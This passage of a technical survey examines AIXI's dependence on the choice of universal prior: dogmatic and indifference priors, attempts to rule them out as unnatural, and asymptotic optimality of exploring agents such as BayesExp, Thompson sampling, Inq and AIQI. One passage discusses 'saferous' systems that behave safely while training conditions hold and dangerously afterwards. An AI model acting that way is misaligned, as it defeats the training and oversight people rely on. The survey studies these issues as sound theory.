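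This also explains why AIXI has no invariance theorem. Such a theorem would have to limit how much reward AIXI can lose when the reference machine changes, as the interpreter's length limits a predictor's extra errors. Changing the machine changes the prior's weights, and even a modest change in the weights can determine whether an agent ever gathers the evidence that would correct them.

### Where the dogmatic prior loses its hold

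AIXI is guaranteed to follow π only while it expects more than ε reward from doing so. Suppose the true environment is deterministic, gives no reward for following π, and gives reward 1 forever after any departure. The longer AIXI follows π without reward, the closer its estimate of the value of following π comes to 0. But the true environment always fits what AIXI has observed, so it keeps some of the weight, and the expected value of departing never falls below a fixed positive amount. AIXI therefore eventually departs, and the first reward of 1 rules out ν.

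A dogmatic prior therefore cannot keep AIXI forever on a policy that yields no reward, but it can if the policy yields even a little. Leike and Hutter give two examples. In a bandit problem, the prior can make AIXI keep playing any machine with a positive expected payout, such as one that pays out 2 percent of the time when the machine next to it pays out 90 percent of the time. In a partially observable Markov decision process, AIXI can get stuck in any loop that brings some expected reward.

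The threat of endless punishment also fails against an agent that looks only one step ahead. In the example with the sequence of ones, such an agent soon learns that the dogmatic policy's next guess of 0 will earn nothing. Guessing 1 might earn a reward now, and the agent ignores what happens later, so it guesses 1. With a longer horizon, guessing 0 was worth 1/7 or 2/7 because of the correct guesses to come, which was more than the agent expected from departing from the policy.

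For this short horizon, Hutter had already proved in 2000 that AIXI makes only finitely many errors on any computable sequence. Let *w* be the weight of the true environment. A correct guess earns a reward with probability at least *w* in the mixture. If the agent guesses wrong, its guess must have had at least as high a probability of reward, so environments with a combined weight of at least *w* would have rewarded it. When no reward comes, the agent rules out all these environments. The total weight is at most 1, so the agent can make at most 1/*w* errors.

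If *w* is 2<sup>−10</sup>, the limit is 1,024 errors, whereas Solomonoff's predictor would make at most about 10. Hutter suspected that AIXI's true limit was much lower but couldn't prove it. A dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 may reduce *w* by a factor of 200, which would raise the limit to 204,800 errors, still a finite number. Hutter left longer horizons for future work. The case of one bit in three shows that no such guarantee holds for every universal prior once the agent looks further ahead.

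Dogmatic priors have no lasting effect in some classes of environments. In a Markov decision process, the agent always sees the current state. The process is ergodic if, roughly, the agent can always get back to any state, so that no mistake is permanent. Hutter proved that if an agent's prior covers only ergodic processes with finitely many states, and the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages, then its value approaches the best attainable value, whatever positive weights it started with.

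Both conditions matter. The environment ν is not in this class, because the agent can never leave its hell. Environments in the class can still impose a long but temporary punishment, which would deter an agent with a fixed horizon just as well as an endless punishment would. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., the next ten steps always contain 99.9 percent of the remaining weight, so a punishment of ten steps is nearly as bad as an eternal one. With discounts of 1/*t*², half of the remaining weight at step 100 lies in roughly the next 100 steps, and at step 1,000 in roughly the next 1,000. Any punishment of a given length therefore eventually becomes short by comparison, and trying out the alternatives becomes worthwhile. Hutter compared horizons of this kind to the habits of people, who at the age of *k* years seldom plan more than *k* years ahead.

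The agent's prior has to exclude permanent traps. A dogmatic prior over all computable environments can keep AIXI stuck even in an ergodic process, where it could recover from any mistake, because AIXI has no safe way to find out that its mistakes are recoverable.

Leike and Hutter observe that their construction works for Bayesian reinforcement learning agents in general, not just AIXI, provided that the environments react to actions and the prior weights can be chosen freely. They attribute the problem to discounting, which gives an agent too little time to explore before it has to start collecting reward, so it relies on its prior from the beginning and never corrects it. One remedy is to make the agent explore even when it calculates that another action has higher expected reward.

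### AIXI as a relative theory

Leike and Hutter's theorems show that bad priors exist. They leave open whether an AIXI built on an ordinary programming language would do nothing, and whether the bad priors can be dismissed as unnatural. Leike and Hutter had also asked whether AIXI succeeds in every bandit problem, every Markov decision process or every sequence prediction task. The theorems show that universality doesn't guarantee any of these without further assumptions about the reference machine.

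"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence", dependent on the choice of universal machine, as Sunehag and Hutter had already proposed in 2014. The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent has no definite meaning without a specified prior. Genewein and colleagues specify Solomonoff's prior in their version of the claim, but its weights depend on the reference machine. For finite lifetimes, there is a universal prior under which an agent that does nothing is the most intelligent.

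Balanced Pareto optimality and maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence are therefore degenerate in a different way from Pareto optimality. Once the prior is fixed, they usually separate better policies from worse ones. But if any universal prior is allowed, some choice of prior can rank almost any policy highest, and neither definition gives a reason to choose one prior over another.

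## Whether the bad priors can be ruled out as unnatural

The obvious reply to these theorems is that nobody would choose such a prior. Ordinary programming languages don't make every program longer than the agent's lifetime or reserve half the weight for an environment that enforces one policy. If only natural machines count, AIXI might still deserve to be called optimal.

Leike and Hutter accept part of this reply. They write that the machines behind both priors "should be considered unnatural", and they hope their results will guide the search for a natural machine. But the reply still needs a criterion that excludes the bad machines without just listing them, and a reason to think AIXI does well on the machines that remain.

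### Short interpreters

One criterion, which Leike and Hutter trace to Hutter's 2005 book, is that an ordinary machine should be able to run the new machine's programs with a short interpreter. They also consider the converse, that the new machine should be able to run the ordinary machine's programs with a short interpreter. Together, these criteria are meant to keep the new machine from having very short programs for environments that are complicated by ordinary standards.

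Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on these compiler sizes for their constructions. In the table, *U* is the original machine, *m* is the agent's lifetime, π is the enforced policy, and *K* measures complexity on *U*. The bounds in the middle column also include a small constant.

| Bad machine | Extra bits to run it on *U* | Extra bits to run *U* on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | *K*(*U*) + *K*(*m*) | *m* |
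| Dogmatic | *K*(*U*) + *K*(π) + *K*(ε) | log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε), rounded up |

The indifference machine has a short description, because the only input its interpreter needs is the lifetime, and the number one million takes just 20 binary digits. But running an ordinary program on this machine takes a million extra bits if the lifetime is a million steps. Requiring short interpreters in both directions therefore excludes this machine unless the lifetime is very short.

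The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. With ε = 0.01, it can run the original machine's programs after a prefix of only 7 bits, which has probability 1/128, close to 0.01. (The proof gives the original mixture a weight of ε/2, which strictly requires 8 bits.) For the original machine to run the dogmatic machine's programs, it needs an interpreter that contains the policy, so the interpreter's length grows with the policy's complexity. A limit on this length excludes policies that take a long program to state, but not "do nothing" or "always go left", which take very few bits.

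Allowing fewer than 7 extra bits doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the original machine's programs may be only one bit longer on the new machine. The new machine can still give half of its weight to the punishing environment and half to the original mixture. Departing from the policy then has an expected reward of at most 0.5, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.5 from doing so. It could spend its life pulling a lever that gives a reward of 0.6 when the one next to it gives 1. With a limit of three bits, the punishing environment can have 7/8 of the weight, and any expected reward above 1/8 is enough to keep AIXI following the policy.

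Leike and Hutter raise a more basic objection. Interpreter lengths measure how close one machine is to another, but someone has to choose the machine to measure from. If that machine were dogmatic, the machines close to it would count as natural.

### A random walk over machines

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a starting point by considering all universal machines at once. When a universal machine reads random bits, the bits may make it imitate another given machine from then on. This is more likely when the interpreter for that machine is shorter. The probabilities of these switches define a random walk from machine to machine.

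Müller looked for a stationary distribution, which assigns each machine a share of the total probability that stays the same after every step of the walk. Machines that many others can imitate using short programs would get large shares, and contrived machines would get small ones. Such a distribution would have been a good candidate for a natural weighting of the machines.

No stationary distribution exists. The proof constructs an endless chain of universal machines, each imitating the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the chain. If these probabilities are, for example, 3/4, 15/16, 63/64 and so on, their product is about 0.69, so a walk that reaches the first machine has a 69 percent chance of moving along the chain forever.

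In a stationary distribution, every machine on the chain would then need at least 0.69 times the first machine's share. The shares sum to 1, so infinitely many machines cannot all have more than some fixed positive share, and the first machine's share must be zero. Every other universal machine has some chance of emulating the first and would pass part of any share it had to it, so all the other shares must be zero too.

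Leike and Hutter call this attempt remarkable but unsuccessful. It concerned the complexity and probability of strings, which matter for prediction. Even if the distribution had existed, someone would still have had to prove that an agent using it acts well.

### Symmetry between reward and punishment

In 2013 Shane Legg and Joel Veness described a "symmetric" universal prior, under which a policy that picks every action at random has a Legg-Hutter intelligence of 1/2. One way to build such a prior is to pair each environment with a twin of equal weight that gives a reward of 1 − *r* wherever the original gives *r*. If we leave aside environments that may end, any policy that ignores its rewards then scores exactly 1/2, because its scores in each environment and its twin add up to 1. "Do nothing" is such a policy, so it cannot score 0.99 under any symmetric prior.

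Symmetry also weakens the dogmatic prior. The punishing environment now has a counterpart that pays 1 forever after a departure. If the mixture they both copy is itself symmetric, the two make the same predictions for as long as the agent conforms, so experience never favours one over the other. The possible reward offsets the possible punishment, which makes departing worth about 0.5, so AIXI no longer stays with a lever from which it expects only 0.02.

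But an agent that has come to expect 0.6 from one lever will still never try the lever that pays 1. A designer who knows the true rewards can do more damage by making the punishing environment predict rewards of 0.02 for conforming. Its twin then predicts 0.98, so the first reward of 0.02 nearly eliminates the twin, and with it the prospect of heaven. Symmetry doesn't exclude the indifference prior either, because if the original machine treats rewards symmetrically, scrambling the agent's actions gives every policy a score of 1/2.

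### Proposals from the theory of prediction

Work published in 2026 has returned to the choice of machine, but its theorems concern only prediction. Even for prediction, the choice matters more than the invariance theorem suggests. That theorem applies to two machines fixed in advance. Sterkenburg points out that if one fixes the string first and then chooses the machines, the difference between its two complexities can be any size. For example, a typical string of a thousand random bits has a complexity of about a thousand bits on an ordinary machine, but one can build a universal machine that prints it from a one-bit program. For any two universal predictors of Solomonoff's kind, there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge, though these sequences are not computable.

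Sterkenburg doubts that the theory can select a natural machine. The theory justifies all universal predictors equally, by their eventual success on every computable sequence, so an argument for preferring one needs some other basis. He thinks such arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", assumptions about which patterns to expect.

He also reports a dilemma posed by Sven Neth. Defenders of Solomonoff's theory can answer worries about the choice of machine by saying that the predictors agree in the long run, and worries about computability by saying that computable approximations are good enough. They cannot give both answers, because two approximations may never agree.

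Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, replace absolute simplicity with accessibility, which is how short a pointer to something can be given what the observer already has. For example, someone with a copy of *Hamlet* can refer to it by title instead of spelling out the text. They propose that everyone agree on one simple reference machine, *U*, as a Schelling point, a choice people can settle on because it stands out. Each observer then gives that machine access to a store of background information, which may include interpreters for other languages. If a different machine would have been better, the observer can add an interpreter for it and then needs only a short pointer to use it. They conclude that "the specific choice of *U* matters little", provided that a few special machines have short interpreters.

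Their main theorem is that a rival can predict much better than this universal predictor only if the rival's program contains information about the data that the observer lacks. This is a good answer to the worry that someone might choose an unsuitable language for prediction. But it makes the prior relative to the observer, since a machine with a finite store of information is equivalent to another universal machine with that information built in.

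The theorem also measures error by logarithmic loss, which lets a predictor hedge by spreading its probability. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the bound fails if the predictor must choose 0 or 1 and is penalized for each mistake. An adversary can construct an uncomputable sequence on which the universal predictor gets every bit wrong, while one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" gets at least half right. They note that many real settings require committing to an action.

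A pointer of a few bits is not negligible for an agent like AIXI, since one bit was enough to keep it at the worse lever. Background information could even make the problem worse, because a store that contains the World Wide Web contains many written codes of conduct. An environment that punishes every departure from one of them would then have a fairly short program.

Another idea is to average over machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives every universal machine a positive weight and mixes the predictors they define. Data then shift the weights towards machines that predict well. If the data come from a source whose initial weight is 1/1024, the total excess loss is less than 10 bits, which for a thousand sequences averages less than 0.01 bits per sequence.

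However, Young also proves that mixtures of this kind form exactly the same class as the original universal priors, so every universal prior, even a strange one, is the average for some choice of weights over machines. Young takes this as a partial answer to Hutter's question of how to identify natural machines. If some smaller class of machines has better properties, arbitrary weights over machines will not pick it out. Averaging only replaces the arbitrary choice of machine with an arbitrary choice of weights, which Müller's stationary distribution would have determined.

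Young argues that the 2015 results are compatible with the optimality of Solomonoff's method because the method's error bounds, though finite, can be arbitrarily large. Large bounds do not explain the damage the dogmatic prior does, because that prior barely raises them.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, examine what happens when a predictor only approximates the universal mixture. Let η be the approximation error, measured as the extra logarithmic loss on data drawn from the mixture. If one averages over environments with the weights used in training, the approximation adds at most η ln 2 to the squared prediction error. Now suppose the test uses the weights of a different machine, and that program lengths on the two machines differ by at most *c* bits. The excess error is then at most of the order of

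$$c + 4^{c}\,\eta.$$

The factor 4<sup>*c*</sup> bounds how much larger an environment's weight can be on the new machine. The difference in program length contributes a factor of up to 2<sup>*c*</sup>, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 contributes up to another 2<sup>*c*</sup>. For *c* = 10 the product is about a million, so η would have to be around one in a million to keep the second term near 1. For a 500-bit interpreter the product is about 10<sup>301</sup>. Li and Teng acknowledge that these constants may be large.

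For an exact predictor, η is zero and only the modest term *c* remains. An approximate predictor can be nearly right on average but badly wrong in environments that had little weight in training, and a new machine may give those environments more weight. The choice of machine may therefore matter much more for predictors that people can build than for the ideal one.

### A long learning phase

Another reply is that operators could keep the prior and correct its effects. Before the agent starts making its own decisions, they could override its actions for a long time and force it to try many things. The resulting evidence would outweigh the prior's bias.

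Operators can overcome the exact prior of 2015 by forcing AIXI to depart from the enforced policy once. The punishing environment then predicts reward 0 forever, whatever AIXI does, so it no longer gives AIXI a reason to prefer one action to another. AIXI bases all further decisions on the original mixture, even if it never receives a reward that would refute the punishing environment.

A learning phase does not remove slightly different environments. Suppose the environment punishes departures only from step one million onward. During a shorter learning phase, it makes the same predictions as the original mixture, so it keeps its full weight and starts to deter the agent later. A longer phase would defeat this prior, but the operators would have to know how long is enough, and that depends on the prior.

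No learning phase is long enough if the punishment depends on something that never happens during it. For example, an environment might punish departures only after the agent observes an announcement that its training is over. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in training AI systems. They define "saferous" as safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training and fails afterwards, the training fits both "safe" and "saferous" behaviour.

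Forced exploration is also unsafe when some actions would destroy the agent or do lasting harm. The operators cannot let the agent try everything, so they have to decide in advance which dangers are real. A learning phase can therefore correct a prior whose faults the operators roughly understand, in situations they can safely reproduce, but it cannot make every universal prior acceptable.

### Monster-barring or refinement

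Excluding the bad priors looks like monster-barring in Lakatos's sense. The machines that define these priors were called "unnatural" because of what they do to AIXI. The term has no agreed definition, and no proof that AIXI does well uses it. Werndl's complaint about monster-barring applies, because nobody knows whether AIXI does well with the machines that remain. Excluding the 2015 machines would still leave the one-bit version and infinitely many others.

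On the other side, Hutter restricted the choice of machine before the counterexamples appeared. In his 2005 book he already asked for short interpreters, and in its summary he required a "reasonable" machine. The critics arguably stretched the notion of a universal prior by allowing any positive weights, much as Lakatos's pupil accused people of stretching the word "polyhedron". An exclusion can also be justified before anyone finds the best reason for it, as when mathematicians stopped counting 1 as a prime. Martin-Löf's repair of the definition of randomness was also a legitimate restriction.

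The case for refinement is weaker than these comparisons suggest. Hutter stated his 2002 optimality theorems for arbitrary positive weights, so the critics used the concept as he had defined it. Martin-Löf's restriction was convincing because it combined an exact condition with a theorem about everything that meets it, and no proposal so far has both. For now, dismissing the bad priors as unnatural is monster-barring, although the search for a natural machine could still lead to a refinement.

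Lakatos's better method suggests looking for the missing condition at the step where the proof fails. A proof that AIXI does well would have to show that AIXI tries the alternatives often enough to learn their value, and the dogmatic prior makes this step fail. The missing condition should therefore limit how strongly a prior may predict punishment for untried actions. Interpreter lengths address this only indirectly. The symmetric prior comes closer because it restricts predictions about rewards.

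Any such condition would have a drawback, because some untried actions do lead into permanent traps. An agent whose prior could never deter it from an untried action would try those too.

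## Asymptotic optimality, a criterion that excludes AIXI

The remaining criterion, asymptotic optimality, is defined without reference to a prior. An agent satisfies it if, given unlimited time, the agent comes to act as well as possible in whatever environment it faces. AIXI fails to satisfy it under every universal prior, although several other agents succeed.

### Self-optimising policies

Hutter's first criterion of this kind, from 2002, was self-optimisation. Write $R_\nu^\pi(m)$ for the total reward that policy π can expect in environment ν over the first *m* steps. The policy is self-optimising in a class if, for every environment ν in the class,

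$$\frac{1}{m}\Bigl(\max_{\tilde\pi}R_\nu^{\tilde\pi}(m)-R_\nu^{\pi}(m)\Bigr)\to 0\quad\text{as } m\to\infty.$$

The agent may make expensive mistakes while it learns, provided that their cost per step vanishes over a long life.

The heaven and hell example shows that no policy is self-optimising for the class of all computable environments. In environment A, going left at the first step leads to heaven, and in environment B, going right does. Both environments are computable. An agent that goes left with probability *p* falls short of the best average reward by 1 − *p* in A and by *p* in B, however long it lives, and one of these shortfalls is at least 1/2. Hutter proved that AIXI is self-optimising in any class where some policy is, but that theorem doesn't apply to this class.

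One could instead measure value only from the present history onward. Once the first step has put the agent in heaven or hell, its actions no longer affect its reward, so every policy is as good as the best one. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) states self-optimisation this way, but requires the policy's value to approach the best attainable value along every possible history, including those the agent's own actions would never produce.

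This requirement is still too strong, as a postponed version of heaven and hell shows. At every step the agent can stay, for a reward of 1/2, or jump. Jumping brings reward 1 forever in one environment, called flight, and reward 0 forever in the other, called fall. Suppose the agent has only ever stayed, perhaps because somebody forced it to. Let *D* be the expected share of the remaining discount that belongs to the agent's jump and the steps after it.

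| Environment | Best value | Agent's value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 1 | 1/2 + *D*/2 | (1 − *D*)/2 |
| Fall | 1/2 | 1/2 − *D*/2 | *D*/2 |

The two shortfalls add up to 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4 no matter how long the agent has stayed. Therefore, no policy can approach the best value in both environments along this history.

### Strong, weak and in mean

Asymptotic optimality requires the agent's value to converge to the optimal value only along the histories the agent produces. Let the shortfall after a history *h* be $V_\nu^*(h)-V_\nu^\pi(h)$, where $V_\nu^*(h)$ is the best value any policy can attain from *h* onward. The criterion has several versions, which differ in how the shortfall must converge to zero.

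| Version | Requirement in every environment of the class |
|---|---|
| Strong | With probability 1, the shortfall tends to 0 |
| Weak | With probability 1, the average of the shortfalls so far tends to 0 |
| In mean | The expected shortfall at step *t* tends to 0 as *t* grows |

Strong optimality implies the other two. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, neither of those implies the other.

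*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates strong and weak asymptotic optimality with two slot machines, one that pays two times in three and one that pays one time in three. Suppose an agent pulls the worse machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one at all other times. It pulls the worse machine only 20 times in the first million steps, so its average shortfall tends to zero. But with discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, its value still drops by about 1/6 just before each of these pulls, however late they come. On this pair of machines, the agent therefore meets the requirement for weak optimality but not for strong optimality.

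Now suppose the agent pulls the worse machine with probability 1/*t* at step *t*. It will make about 14 such pulls on average in the first million steps, and with probability 1 it will make infinitely many in total. Its shortfall still tends to zero, because value is an expectation over the agent's own random choices and a bad pull at any particular step becomes less and less likely. An agent that randomises can therefore explore forever and still approach optimal value.

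### Why AIXI fails

According to Lattimore and Hutter, Hutter conjectured in his 2005 book that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal, and extended the result to any fixed prior. He returned to the subject in 2013, and Leike's thesis restates the proof.

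The proof starts with an environment in which working gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. The agent can instead go searching, which gives no reward and keeps it away from work for a long time. If it leaves at step *t*, at most 1/*t* of the remaining discount is left when it returns.

Suppose AIXI went searching infinitely often. Each time it left, its true value would be at most 1/*t*, which tends to zero. AIXI's estimates of its own policy's value converge to the true values, so its estimates at these times would also tend to zero. But AIXI could always work forever instead. The dull environment is deterministic and fits everything that has happened, so its weight never falls below its initial value *w*, and AIXI must value working forever at *w*/2 or more. Because AIXI maximises expected reward, it cannot keep choosing an option that it values at less than *w*/2, so it goes searching only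 finitely often.

Now take a second environment that is identical to the first until some time after AIXI's last search. From then on, searching immediately leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI acts the same way in both environments because only searching would tell them apart, and it never searches again. It keeps earning 1/2 per step when it could earn 1, so its shortfall is 1/2 at every later step, and it fails all three versions of the criterion.

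Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The proof applies to every universal prior, using a different pair of environments for each, whereas a dogmatic prior has to be specially constructed.

Cohen and colleagues work through a small example of an agent that stops exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never yielding 1, 1/4 to its yielding 1 from the start, and smaller probabilities to later steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it never yields 1 rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent takes action 0 forever, even if action 1 starts yielding 1 at step 1,000.

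### Agents that keep exploring

An agent that explores at random with probability 1/*t* at step *t* learns enough when there are only a few slot machines, but not in general. If an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent can expect to explore at just 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 of these steps in its infinite life. An agent that explores one step at a time and then turns back will also not reach a reward that lies behind a long series of unrewarded steps.

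BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, combines AIXI with an agent that seeks only knowledge. It measures knowledge by information gain, the expected reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it is in. An experiment that tells two deterministic environments apart yields 1 bit if they are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits if one already has probability 0.99.

BayesExp explores when the best available plan would gain more information than a threshold that slowly falls to zero. It then follows that plan for a whole effective horizon, the period that contains nearly all of its remaining discount. Otherwise it acts like AIXI for one step. If its initial uncertainty is finite, it can gain only a finite amount of information, so it explores less and less often. Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

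Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between treatments or slot machines with uncertain results, explores by random sampling, without measuring information. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved that this method is asymptotically optimal in mean for any discount with a finite sum and any countable class that contains the true environment.

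The idea behind the result is easiest to see when the environments are deterministic. If the agent draws an environment that overstates the reward its policy will earn, it receives less than expected and learns from that. If it draws one where the best achievable reward is too low, it may learn nothing, because the true environment may look the same under the policy it then follows. But the true environment keeps some weight, so the agent also keeps drawing it or others like it, and the higher rewards it then receives are evidence against the pessimistic hypotheses.

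Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent commits to each policy it draws for a whole horizon. In an example from Leike's thesis, exploring takes two unrewarded steps. After the first step, the agent would do better to turn back, but it continues with its policy. With a discount factor of 1/2, it loses at least 1/8 in value each time this happens, and this happens infinitely often. The thesis leaves open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, although later papers describe it as weakly optimal.

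Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, removed the commitment. Their Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, considers expeditions of every length *m*, each planned to gain as much information as possible. At each step it follows a given expedition with a probability proportional to the expected gain, up to a limit of

$$\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}.$$

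The limit is 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/12 for a two-step one. Because Inq decides again at every step whether to continue, even at the limit it has only a 1 in 144 chance of completing a particular two-step expedition. When it isn't exploring, it acts like AIXI.

The proof that Inq is strongly optimal again relies on there being only a finite amount to learn. The expected gain from the best expedition of each length tends to zero, so the expected gain from every other plan of that length does too. Inq then predicts the results of all such plans almost correctly, including those it doesn't follow, so it can pick a nearly optimal one. Since its probability of exploring also tends to zero, it nearly always acts on that choice.

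Cohen and colleagues also tested approximate versions of the three agents in grid worlds with a single square that dispensed a reward three times out of four. The agents did about equally well on a 10-by-10 grid, but Inq and BayesExp beat Thompson sampling on a 20-by-20 grid. This is probably because the agents planned only six steps ahead, so Thompson sampling moved at random when it drew an environment with a distant dispenser.

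### The impossibility theorem of 2011

Eight years before Inq, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments if the discount is computable. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including the deterministic ones. The results are compatible because Lattimore and Hutter defined policies as deterministic, whereas Inq randomises.

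Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses an environment in which going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 0. A run of downs counts as long if it takes up more than a quarter of the remaining discount. A deterministic agent produces one fixed history in this environment, and its value at the start of each long run is at most 3/8. To be strongly optimal, it must therefore stop making long runs after some step *T*. They then build a second environment in which any long run after step *T* raises the reward for every further down to 1. The agent never makes such a run, so its shortfall stays at 1/4 or more.

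No such *T* exists for a strongly optimal agent that randomises. Long runs of downs become less and less likely but keep occurring, so whatever *T* the designer of the second environment picks, the agent will eventually make one after it.

| Result | Version | Environments | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such policy exists | Strong | Deterministic computable | Deterministic policies, computable discount |
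| BayesExp | Weak | All computable | Horizon grows more slowly than age |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | All computable | None on the discount beyond a finite sum |
| Inq | Strong | All computable | Bounded horizon, random choices |

Several of these results depend on the discount. Lattimore and Hutter proved that with discounts of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. Under these discounts an agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, so it would repeatedly have to explore for as long as it has already lived, and the share of its time spent exploring would never become negligible. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal. In Hutter's theorem about ergodic processes, by contrast, AIXI needs a growing horizon to succeed.

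None of these agents is computable. For any computable deterministic policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent follows the policy and 1 whenever it does something else. The policy always gets 0 there, when it could get 1 at every step. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple modification also rules out strong optimality for computable randomising policies.

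### Agents that predict their own returns

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, which, unlike all of these agents, doesn't model its environment. Given its history and a possible action, AIQI directly predicts its return, the discounted reward it will go on to receive. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small fixed probability it picks an action at random.

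Because AIQI never stops exploring at this rate, it can't be fully optimal. Kim and Lee proved instead that for any ε > 0, one can set up AIQI so that, with probability 1, its shortfall is eventually no more than ε. With a discount factor of 0.9, AIQI can achieve a shortfall of 0.1 by exploring once in 1,000 steps, predicting rewards 66 steps ahead, and rounding the predicted returns to 1,000 levels. This weaker criterion still excludes AIXI, whose shortfall in Orseau's example is 1/2.

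The theorem has one substantial condition, which Kim and Lee call a grain of truth. The hypotheses that AIQI considers must include the true probabilities of its own returns. Those probabilities depend on how AIQI acts, which depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee show that the condition can hold if AIQI has access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device.

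AIQI grew out of Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Instead of planning over all future actions as AIXI does, Self-AIXI models both its environment and its own behaviour, and picks the action that looks best given how it expects to act afterwards. Catt and colleagues offered a proof that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal. Kim and Lee write that this proof rests on unjustified assumptions, and credit Cole Wyeth with pointing this out in 2025. They repair the result by adding random exploration at a fixed rate. The agent then eventually comes within ε of the best value, where ε depends on the exploration rate, but this does not prove the original claim of full optimality.

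Kim and Lee also compare how AIQI and AIXI learn from a history that another policy has produced. AIXI can learn to act optimally from such a history if any policy can. AIQI may still fail, because it learns how well actions turn out when the other policy makes all the later choices. AIXI is better at learning from another policy's exploration, but it doesn't explore enough on its own to be asymptotically optimal.

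### Optimal inside the trap

Lattimore and Hutter noted in 2011 that an agent counts as optimal if it walks into a hell it can't escape, because no policy could do better from there. They considered this unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. Cohen and colleagues gave the example of an agent that kills itself at the first step and receives reward 0 from then on, so it has no shortfall at any later step.

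The criterion can even require such accidents, as the choice between staying and jumping shows. Suppose there is some chance that an agent never jumps. When it never jumps, its probability of ever jumping later tends to zero, so its value in flight stays near 1/2 while the best value is 1. That violates all three versions of the criterion. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore jump with probability 1. Since flight and fall look the same until it jumps, it also jumps in fall, where it receives no reward from then on but still counts as optimal.

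An agent that maximises expected reward and gives flight a probability of 1/4 values jumping at 0.25 and staying at 0.5. It therefore stays forever, which is sensible but fails the criterion. With the settings above and these two actions, AIQI jumps at random at least once every 2,000 steps on average. A co-author of the 2020 paper recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

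In that paper, Cohen and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind. It assumes that the true environment is no heaven, meaning that the agent's value eventually stays below some bound less than 1. They first show that a strongly optimal agent must carry out every computable plan of finite length infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If it carried out a plan only finitely often in such a situation, it would be ignoring the possibility of a computable environment in which doing so one more time leads to reward 1 forever.

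Suppose the plan has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent. The chance of surviving it 1,000 times is at most about 0.004 percent, and the chance of surviving it infinitely often is zero. By the theorem, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability stop recurring. A slightly weaker version holds for weakly optimal agents.

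Cohen and colleagues apply this to the agent's destruction and call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself. That description is questionable. They acknowledge that it doesn't fit a chess program, which loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that in the real world almost any useful ability brings some means of self-destruction, and they point out that mental hospitals regard even pens as a danger. The theorem also doesn't rule out that an agent might put itself out of danger in some harmless way, and it gives no timescale, so the destruction could be very far off. But the example of jumping doesn't depend on the disputed notion of incapacity, and it is enough to show that the criterion can require a ruinous experiment.

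The criterion works better where mistakes are recoverable. Leike's thesis proves that if an agent can always recover most of its lost value, and the discount meets some mild conditions, then asymptotic optimality in mean keeps the agent's average loss per step, counted from its first step, close to zero in the long run. In such environments the criterion does what Hutter wanted from self-optimisation. For environments with traps, Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest aim. Their agent Mentee leaves all exploration to a mentor, so its safety and performance depend on the mentor. It defers more often when there is more to learn. If its horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help.

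Even without traps, the criterion doesn't limit how long an agent may take to learn or how much reward it may lose while learning. An agent that does nothing for a trillion steps and then starts to act like Inq is also strongly optimal. Leike's thesis gives a less artificial example, in which one slot machine pays 1 − ε for certain, one of *n* others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With *n* = 100 and ε = 0.01, Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the others on average before it finds the best one. Even if it tries each only once, it then needs about 5,000 pulls of the best machine, each gaining 0.01 over the certain machine, to make up for the loss. With a discount factor of 0.9, always playing the certain machine is better than looking for the best one.

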